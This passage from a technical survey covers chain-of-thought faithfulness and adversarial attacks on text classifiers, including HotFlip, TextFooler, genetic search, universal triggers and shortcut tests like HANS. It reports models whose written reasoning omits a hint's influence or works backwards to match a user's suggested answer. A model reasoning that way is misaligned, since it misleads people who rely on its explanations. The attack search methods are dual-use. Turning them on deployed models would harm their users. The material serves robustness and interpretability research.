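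However, some of the words, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", can easily occur in thousands of tokens of reasoning without referring to the hint. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but I think it is too large to be caused only by such words, so reading the answers alone would miss many admissions in the reasoning.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought is not necessarily unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A transformer's computation runs through many units at once, so a description in a few sentences has to leave most of it out, but it can still be accurate about what it includes.

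We can add a hint to the toy classifier as a fifth input, "a professor dislikes this film", with a weight of −2. The score of "not bad" then falls from 1 to −1 and the label becomes negative. If the classifier explains this by writing that "bad" subtracts 2 points, the explanation is true, but it omits the professor's opinion, which changed the label. Whether we call this omission unfaithful or incomplete, the explanation is useless to somebody who wants to know whether the hint affected the result.

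Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test in every setting. They then ran other tests on the chains that failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in the setting with the highest rate. The chain therefore often affected the answer, but in most settings the answer usually stayed the same without it.

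They also let the models try again, on the theory that a model which leaves out the hint for lack of space will mention it in some other attempt. If a model mentions the hint with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k chains does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. It hardly rose for subtler hints, such as black squares marking the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness.

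I find this the weakest part of their case. If p, the chance that a single chain mentions the hint, were the same for every question, a value of 0.13 would be enough to reach 0.89 with 16 chains. A user who reads one chain would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The flat curves for subtler hints could mean p is close to zero.

Their third argument is about cause and effect. A hint can influence the answer directly, or by changing the chain, which then influences the answer. To separate these routes, they combined questions and chains from runs with and without the hint:

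direct effect = P(hinted question, ordinary chain) − P(ordinary question, ordinary chain)

indirect effect = P(ordinary question, hinted chain) − P(ordinary question, ordinary chain)

Here P is the probability of the answer that the hint suggests. Suppose P is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the altered chain, 0.40 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only the altered chain. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets, so the chains influenced the answers even though they didn't mention the professor.

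But a hint can influence the answer through the chain while the chain misrepresents that influence. The Anthropic researchers who studied addition gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the value was 0.8, but the attribution graph showed that this number came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards. When the researchers suggested other answers, the chain changed to arrive at those.

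If someone removed the hint and kept this chain, the written 0.8 would presumably still lead the model to 4, so the chain would pass the test for an indirect effect. But the chain presents 0.8 as the value of the cosine, although the model chose it to fit the user's answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful. However, their tests show only that a chain influences the answer, not that it is true.

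### Finding the steps that matter

Even if a chain influences the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it did so. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by running the model again from that point. They define the advantage of a step as

advantage = P(same final answer | chain up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | chain before the step)

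and estimate each probability from 50 new continuations. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The two remarks look much alike, but the second one uncovered a wrong sign.

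Du and colleagues collected 1,800 solutions to maths problems from each of three Qwen3 models. They counted a step as consequential if it very likely changed the probability of a correct answer by more than 0.1. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps qualified. When other language models tried to identify these steps by reading the solutions, the best did better than chance but much worse than the noise in the measurements would allow.

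They then trained models specifically to find consequential steps. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the best achievable figure of about 61%. In correct solutions the figure was only 8% to 16%, although about 72% was achievable. The wrong solutions may have been easier because the decisive step was often the one that stated the answer. A reader who wants to know how a model solved a problem would get little help from the text.

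A step's advantage measures how much it changes the model's chance of success, so a necessary step can have no advantage. Suppose a model evaluating a logical expression always works out the first part correctly. Writing that part down doesn't change its chance of success, because every new continuation would include it too, but the model may still need that part to reach the answer.

Du and colleagues also applied their measure to hints. They asked the smallest model about 100 moral disputes, with and without a suggested verdict. Without the suggestion, 58% of its chains contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. This fits with the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava found. A chain written with a hint can push the model towards the hinted answer after the hint is removed, but while the hint is present, it has often determined the answer before the chain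 begins.

### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Some of what decides a model's answer never appears in its written reasoning. When Jia and Mu planted errors in school maths, Gemma reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases. They think Gemma took arithmetic shortcuts that bypass the written chain. The exact percentage depends on the instructions they gave to the model that sorted the cases.

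Zaman and Srivastava looked for such hidden influences inside the models. They applied the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words, to chains that never mentioned the Stanford professor. At some positions, words such as "professor" were among the five strongest words in at least one layer. This often happened near the word "answer", near turning points such as "however", and at the start of a numbered step. These traces show that the hint can be present inside the model when the text doesn't mention it, but they don't show that the traces affect the answer.

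## How adversarial text is defined and found

An attack starts from an input that the model handles correctly and searches for a similar one on which it fails, whereas the methods described so far trace an output back to what led to it. The idea of such attacks comes from image recognition, where adversarial examples are easy to define. Much of the trouble with adversarial text comes from trying to apply that definition to language.

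### The smallest change

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) defines the problem for images. Let x be the list of an image's pixel values, f the classifier, and l a wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change. The definition doesn't mention the right answer, and for images it hardly needs to. If nobody can see the change, a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog.

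Belinkov and Glass give two reasons why the approach used for images doesn't work for text. It isn't clear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and words can't change in small steps as pixels can, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient from one sentence to another. A small change to a text can also change the right answer. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" alters only one word, but a classifier should then give a different label.

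A definition for text therefore needs an explicit condition on the right answer. If y(x) is the right answer for x, as people judge it, then x′ is an adversarial example made from x when

f(x) = y(x), y(x′) = y(x) and f(x′) ≠ y(x′)

A changed text is adversarial if the model answered correctly on the original, the correct answer is still the same, and the model now gets it wrong. Attackers usually also limit how much of the text they change.

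People can't judge each of the thousands of candidates that a program searches through, so the program replaces the condition y(x′) = y(x) with one it can compute. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is an automatic similarity score and ε is a threshold. The main dispute about these attacks is now whether such scores are a good enough substitute for human judgement.

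*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that an attacker might impose and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Condition | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Same meaning | "a winter's day" instead of "a summer's day" |
| Correct grammar | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Few characters changed | "5umm3r's" and similar spellings throughout |
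| No sign of tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The requirements for adversarial text depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, but people who share pirated documents may not care if the text looks altered. An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

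### Kinds of attack

Attacks can be white-box or black-box. Hard-label attacks are black-box attacks that need only the model's answer, not its probabilities.

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output, such as labelling a sports report as business news or putting a chosen keyword into a translation. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, so the two kinds are the same when there are only two labels. Belinkov and Glass found that most attacks on text were untargeted.

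Attackers can change characters, words or whole sentences. Readers can usually correct a misspelling, so character changes tend to preserve the meaning. Word swaps can look more natural but are much more likely to alter the meaning. Rewriting a sentence gives the attacker the most freedom, but someone then has to check that the meaning has not changed.

### Ranking swaps by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients even though characters can't change gradually. Let e_a be the embedding of the current character, e_b the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated effect of the swap on the loss is

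(e_b − e_a) · g

This resembles the gradient-times-embedding score for a word's importance, with the difference between two embeddings in place of one embedding. The search works as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Use the formula to score every possible replacement at every position.
3. Discard swaps that break the attacker's conditions.
4. Make the swap with the highest score, compute a new gradient, and repeat until the label changes or the attacker reaches a limit on changes.

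For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, trying every one-character swap would take 13,800 runs of the model. The formula ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. To find swaps that work well together, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step. They treated an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since every later character in the word shifts one place.

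We can try the search on the toy classifier with the review "a dull film". None of these words is in the classifier's vocabulary, so z = 0 and the label is negative, which is correct. The attacker wants to raise z by adding one of the four words in the vocabulary. The gradients are 2 for "great", 1 for "Oscar", −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad", so "great" ranks first. But adding "great" would turn the complaint into praise, or at least into something contradictory, so the condition on the right answer rules it out. "Oscar" ranks second. "A dull Oscar film" is still a complaint, but the added word raises z to 1, so the classifier labels the review positive.

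The estimates are exact here because h remains 0, but they fail for pairs of changes that activate h. Adding both "not" and "bad" would raise the score by 1, whereas the estimate from the gradients is a drop of 3. A search that ranks changes one at a time would probably never try this pair.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news reports character by character and sorts them into four topics. In one report, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it produced wrong labels with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of reports. Such a classifier is sensitive to small spelling changes because it builds its representation of a word from the letters. After "local" became "loral", the words with the most similar representations included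 "moral" and "coral".

Attacking whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words. With one or two swaps, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. One was a scathing review that conceded the film had a good name, and replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label.

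### Replacing the most important words

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, needs only the model's probabilities. It ranks the words by their leave-one-out scores, raising a word's score if removing it changes the label. It then goes through the words from most to least important, skipping common ones such as "the".

For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using embeddings built to bring synonyms together and keep antonyms apart. It keeps those with the same part of speech, tries each in the sentence, and discards any that make the sentence too dissimilar to the original. If any of the remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that reduces the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

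Suppose TextFooler attacks the toy classifier's label for "a great film". Deleting "great" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.88 to 0.5, and deleting "film" has no effect, so TextFooler replaces "great" first. It substitutes "terrific", a good synonym that isn't in the classifier's vocabulary. The score falls to 0 and the label becomes negative.

The table shows results for BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
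|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |

The ranking matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the short reviews but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. They also describe TextFooler's obvious weaknesses. It changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", which confuses two senses of "show". Replacing "kid" with "girl" can be harmless in a film review, but it changes the right answer if the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from a description of a running kid, because the description doesn't say that the kid is a girl.

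### Searching with a population

A search that always makes the best-looking swap can get stuck if two changes work only in combination. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm instead, which improves a whole population of altered texts at once. They build these texts with a small routine that picks a word at random, finds up to eight near-synonyms, keeps the four that a language model considers most likely in that context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The full search has these steps:

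1. Apply the routine to the original text 60 times to make 60 altered versions.
2. Score each version by the probability the model gives to the wrong label.
3. Stop if the best version already gets that label. Otherwise, copy it unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the remaining places with "children". Draw two parents, favouring high scores, and take each word at random from one parent or the other.
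5. Apply the routine once to each child, and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

Against an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, the search succeeded on 97% of the texts and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeatedly applying the word-swapping routine to a single text succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. The model originally labelled a review containing "terrible acting, terrible plot" negative with 78% confidence. After the search changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" and "kids" to "youngsters", among other swaps, the model labelled it positive with 60% confidence. The success rate on SNLI was lower, at 70%, since sentences of about nine words leave few words to change.

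Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but TextFooler used both a different search and looser conditions for accepting substitutes. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both searches on BERT under the same conditions. On short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1%), so TextFooler's higher reported success rates had come from accepting poorer substitutes. The genetic search, however, needed about 3,200 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's.

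### Typos in translation

Some models fail so easily that an attacker doesn't need to search. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) misspelled words in French, German and Czech talks and had three systems translate them into English. In different versions, they swapped two neighbouring letters inside each word of four or more letters, replaced one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard, or scrambled words completely. For natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia articles and language learners' essays and substituted them wherever a word had one, which affected about 40% of the German words.

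The table gives BLEU scores for German.

| System | Clean text | Letters swapped | Keyboard typo | Natural errors | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents words through their characters | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| Reads and writes single characters | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Uses pieces of words | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 |

Scores fell substantially even with less noise than a typo in every word. Fully scrambled words would be hard for human translators too, but a native German speaker easily translated a paragraph with only the letters inside the words scrambled, while the systems produced nonsense. Correcting natural errors with Google's spell-checker before using Google Translate raised the German score from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. For Czech, the spell-checker made the results slightly worse.

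Belinkov and Bisk then trained systems on misspelled text, and the systems learned to handle few kinds of error beyond those they had seen. When trained on scrambled German words, the first system in the table scored 33.6 on scrambled text but only 3.0 on keyboard typos. Training on a mixture of scrambling, typos and natural errors gave scores of about 30 or more on every kind of error and slightly lower scores on clean text. No system trained only on artificial errors did well on natural ones. In a sample of about 40 natural errors in German, a third came from how words sound and another third were missing letters, and the artificial errors included neither kind.

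*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported a more hopeful result on the same translation benchmark. A transformer trained on artificially misspelled text did significantly better on text with many natural misspellings.

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that recent multilingual translation systems and large language models handle many kinds of noise far better than earlier translation systems, even ones with similar scores on clean text. None of the open models they tested used techniques designed to improve robustness to noise. However, robustness still varies by language. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos do more damage when models translate into English than when they translate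 from it, especially from languages with less training data and non-Latin scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian.

### Do the attacks keep the meaning?

The attacks' designers tested them on human readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that readers' median accuracy on news topics was 87.5% for original texts and 85.7% for altered ones. For the genetic attack, 92.3% of readers' labels for altered texts matched the original sentiment. For TextFooler, readers gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI.

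Alzantot and colleagues also asked how different the two versions seemed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which they call small, although the midpoint of the scale is 2.5.

Morris and colleagues argue that asking readers about similarity inflates an attack's scores, because two sentences that differ in a few words look similar even if one of those words reverses the meaning. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This made a positive review negative, so the model's new label was correct.

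In one study, 38% of the adversarial alterations introduced grammatical errors, including ones people almost never make, such as "we wanting". Readers shown a mixture of real and altered reviews told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler with a grammar checker and much stricter similarity thresholds, which they had chosen by surveying readers. The table compares the two versions of the attack on BERT.

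| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original → strict | Success rate (%), original → strict |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |
| SNLI | not tested | 94.5 → 7.2 |
| MNLI (like SNLI, with more varied texts) | not tested | 95.1 → 14.8 |

Most of the fall in the success rate came from requiring closer synonyms. Removing that requirement raised the rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. Some of the remaining attacks were very convincing. One review advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify it as positive.

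Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. I think this conclusion is slightly too strong. An automatic threshold that rejects bad substitutions also rejects some good ones, so the strict success rate is probably too low, just as the original rate is too high. The two sets of human checks also measured different things. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" changes the meaning of a sentence, but doesn't by itself make the review less positive. An attack can therefore fail the test for meaning and still satisfy the definition, which requires only that the right answer stays the same.

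Direct checks of whether altered texts keep their correct label have given worse results for the attacks than early checks did. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on classifiers of sentiment and abusive language, had five people label each of 5,581 altered texts. The original label still applied to 67.6% of them. In one failure, the attack had replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Some of the changed labels may reflect ordinary disagreement, because readers don't always agree with the recorded label of an unaltered text either. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) therefore compares people's accuracy on altered and original texts, and counts only the difference as evidence that an attack changed the correct label.

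In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people judged swapped words by themselves and then in context. Both times, and for every attack, they tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning. Making good swaps is not easy for people either. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who tried to fool a classifier by swapping words needed only a handful of attempts where a program might need thousands, but the quality of their examples was about the same.

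### Checking meaning in 2026

Researchers now often have a language model judge whether an attack has changed the text's meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) attacked models that answer questions from a supplied passage. The attacker could change only the question, and an attack succeeded if the answer was no longer faithful to the passage. They adapted several of their search methods from work on finding strings that get around a model's safety training.

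They count an original question q and its altered version q′ as equivalent only if each entails the other:

Eq(q, q′) = (q entails q′) and (q′ entails q)

This is stricter than requiring the right answer to stay the same. "A dull Oscar film" entails "a dull film", but not the reverse, so our attack on the toy classifier would fail the test even though both reviews are negative. "A terrific film" would presumably pass as a replacement for "a great film".

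Sharma and colleagues filter candidates by sentence similarity during searches that swap one word at a time, because judging every candidate with a language model would be too slow. They apply the entailment test to the final questions. The success rate is the share of originally faithful answers that become unfaithful on an altered question that passes this test.

Word swaps seldom worked under this rule. On ANAH-v2, a set of general questions, the gradient-guided attack succeeded at most 7% of the time against five open models. Methods that had a language model reword the whole question did much better. The table gives success rates for one of these methods, which needs only black-box access.

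| Model | Finance documents (%) | General questions (%) | Deliberately false passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 14 | 47 |
| GPT-5 nano | 25 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 24 | 70 |
| GPT-5 chat | 16 | 10 | 57 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51 | 40 | 57 |

The passages in the last column deliberately contradict common knowledge, so a model that gives the true answer counts as unfaithful. Still, rewording the question can change whether a model relies on the passage or on what it learned in training. Sharma and colleagues mostly tested small, fast models and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

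These rates also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two people reviewed 150 examples, and their agreement with it on equivalence was 0.68 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is substantial, but some of the successful attacks probably changed the question. One method avoided this problem by adding up to three tokens to the end of the question, which the researchers treated as equivalent because the original wording was intact. It had the highest success rate on most of the open models and datasets, but that rate reflects the effect of stray text at the end of a question rather than the effect of rephrasing.

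Other papers combine automatic and human checks. *LBA* (2026), a hard-label attack designed to use few queries, had GPT-4o assess whether altered texts were fluent and kept their label, and had people classify the texts too. An older attack of the same type, HQA-Attack, scored between 13% and 50% for fluency on four datasets. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) studied classifiers meant to tell true statements from lies. People and language models rewrote the statements, and human raters judged how well each rewrite fitted a summary of the original. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites and none of the language models' rewrites.

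*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a collection of 68 automatic edits, ranging from extra spaces to paraphrases. Tran measured how often each kind of edit preserved a text's meaning, using a language model to judge whether 313 pairs of texts meant the same thing. Tran also measured how many characters had changed, since a judge would be expected to approve nearly identical texts. According to the judge, changes to formatting and outer spacing always kept the meaning, and word-level edits such as typos and synonyms kept it 74% of the time. Edits meant to change the content kept it only 15% of the time, so the judge wasn't approving everything.

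Even a doubled space could turn a correct answer to a multiple-choice science question into a wrong one. Average accuracy can hide such effects. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers for each model that Tran tested, but accuracy hardly changed because the edit corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

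## What a model's failures show

A successful attack produces one input on which the model is wrong. One input isn't enough to tell whether the error comes from a rule that the model applies everywhere or from something odd about that input. Researchers who want to learn about the model therefore build groups of inputs on which a suspected rule would cause a recognisable pattern of errors.

Suppose a model answers a text x correctly and somebody changes it to x′. As before, f is the model's answer and y is the right one. The model can then fail in two opposite ways:

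oversensitive: y(x′) = y(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x)

overstable: y(x′) ≠ y(x), but f(x′) = f(x)

The toy classifier makes both kinds of error. It wrongly changes its label from negative to positive when "Oscar" is inserted into "a dull film", and wrongly keeps the positive label when "great" is changed to "not great".

Adversarial examples change the input without changing the right answer, so they can reveal only oversensitivity. A classifier that called every review positive would resist all such attacks, but it would be completely overstable, because its answer would stay the same even when the right answer changed.

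The same wrong answer can also count as either kind of failure, depending on which input it is compared with. The classifier scores "a dull Oscar film" as 1. It has reacted too much to "Oscar" if we compare this with "a dull film". But "an Oscar film" also scores 1, and compared with that, the classifier has failed to react to "dull".

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew this distinction when they tested models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled an answer to the question but wasn't one. Their procedure had four steps:

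1. Alter the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one.
3. Combine the two into a statement.
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" led to the sentence "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The table shows average F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

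| Text added to the paragraph | Four models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| The most harmful approved sentence | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| A random approved sentence | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| Ten words found by search, some from the question | 6.7 | not tested |
| Ten common words found by search | 46.1 | not tested |

Across 16 published models, the most harmful added sentence lowered the average score from 75.4 to 36.4. These models are long out of date, but their errors are still instructive. In 96.6% of the four models' failures, the wrong answer came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's failures. One model was more likely to resist the attack when the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question. The paragraph shared four consecutive words with the question in 41.5% of the model's successes, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Both findings suggest that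 the models were largely matching words between the question and the text.

Jia and Liang call this failure overstability, even though the answer changes when it should stay the same. They use the term because the models treat the added sentence like one that would answer the question, despite the difference in meaning.

Training one of the models on attacked paragraphs raised its score on them from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers. On these paragraphs the retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and the usual fake answers.

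In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of this test on school maths problems. They put irrelevant sentences containing numbers before each problem, which noticeably lowered the accuracy of several small models. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right with every sentence they tried. This standard is demanding because a model that is right 98% of the time with any one sentence would be right with all of 20 sentences only 67% of the time, if its errors were independent.

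### When half the input gives away the answer

Some failures come from shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it. The best-known examples are in natural language inference. To build SNLI, a dataset for this task, crowd workers wrote three sentences (hypotheses) for each image caption (the premise): one that the caption entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open.

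Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It was right about 53% of the time on the more varied MNLI dataset.

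To find the words responsible, they computed for each word and label

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is 0 if the word is equally common under every label. With three equally frequent labels, a word that occurs under only one of them has a value of log 3, or about 1.1, for that label. In the SNLI dataset, "nobody", "no" and "never" indicated contradiction, probably because negating a caption is a quick way to contradict it. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, because many captions described dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" indicated entailment, and the workers' instructions had included the example "There are animals outdoors."

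A classifier that never reads the premise can show that the dataset allows a shortcut, but a model that does read the premise might not use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether such a classifier had labelled each example correctly. Three leading models scored 92% to 93% on the examples it got right and 69% to 73% on the rest. The gap suggests that the models used the shortcut, but the second group may have been harder for other reasons. The models' scores on that group were still about twice what guessing would give.

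Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in the other two groups, so it becomes a clue against contradiction.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that datasets written by language models also give away labels through the hypothesis. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different models may share some patterns. But a dataset can avoid the most obvious clues. Given only the hypotheses from *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models with 27 billion parameters scored 21% to 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

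### A test built around a suspected rule

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) considers three rules that a model might have learned from MNLI instead of learning inference. In its test set, HANS, each rule gives the right answer on half of the examples and the wrong answer on the rest. The table includes the number of MNLI training examples that support or contradict each rule.

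| Rule: a premise entails... | A case where the rule fails | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

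All four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS. They were therefore almost perfect on examples where the rules work and mostly below 10% where the rules fail, although guessing would give 50%. This pattern is much better evidence that the models follow the rules than a drop in average accuracy, which could have many causes. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves. Linguists averaged 97%.

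The models may have been capable of the task even though they failed it. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But another study had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which had few examples that contradicted the rules. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, most of the models did very well.

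As with the distracting sentences, training on similar examples taught new shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues omitted pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis from the training data, but kept pairs in which it doesn't. BERT then scored 0% on the omitted kind, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

### One word that works on every input

An ordinary attack is tailored to one text, so it may reveal little about the model's general habits. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that push a model towards a chosen wrong label ỹ when added to any input. Such a trigger t minimises the average loss over a whole dataset:

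t* = argmin over t of the average of L(ỹ, f(t + x)) over all inputs x

The search used gradients, as in HotFlip, but averaged them over many texts. The table shows the results of putting one word in front of every SNLI hypothesis. The search used the first model but not the second.

| Right label | Added word | Accuracy (%), model used in search | Accuracy (%), unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5 → 0.03 | 90.9 → 0.5 |
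| Entailment | championship | 89.5 → 0.8 | 90.9 → 0.8 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 84.6 → 6.1 | 83.0 → 28.9 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3 → 73.3 | 85.2 → 60.7 |

"Nobody" and "sleeping" are also among the words that Gururangan and colleagues found to indicate contradiction. Their word counts described the data, while the trigger experiments showed that inserting the word changes the model's answer. Together, the two results are good evidence that the models had learned the shortcut. "Nobody" is an imperfect test because a reader might take it as negating the sentence, which could make "contradiction" the right answer. "Championship" doesn't have this problem and lowered accuracy almost as much.

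For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose a wrong answer, such as "january 2014" for "when" questions, and searched for words to put around it. The resulting phrases made one model give the chosen answer to nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. The chosen answer alone worked much less often, so the model must have relied heavily on the words next to an answer.

Some triggers are effective but explain little about the model. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, but it isn't obvious what the classifier had learned about these words.

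### Changes that should alter the answer

Overstable models need a different test. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a dataset's creators make small edits to some of its test examples, usually ones that change the right answer. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example right.

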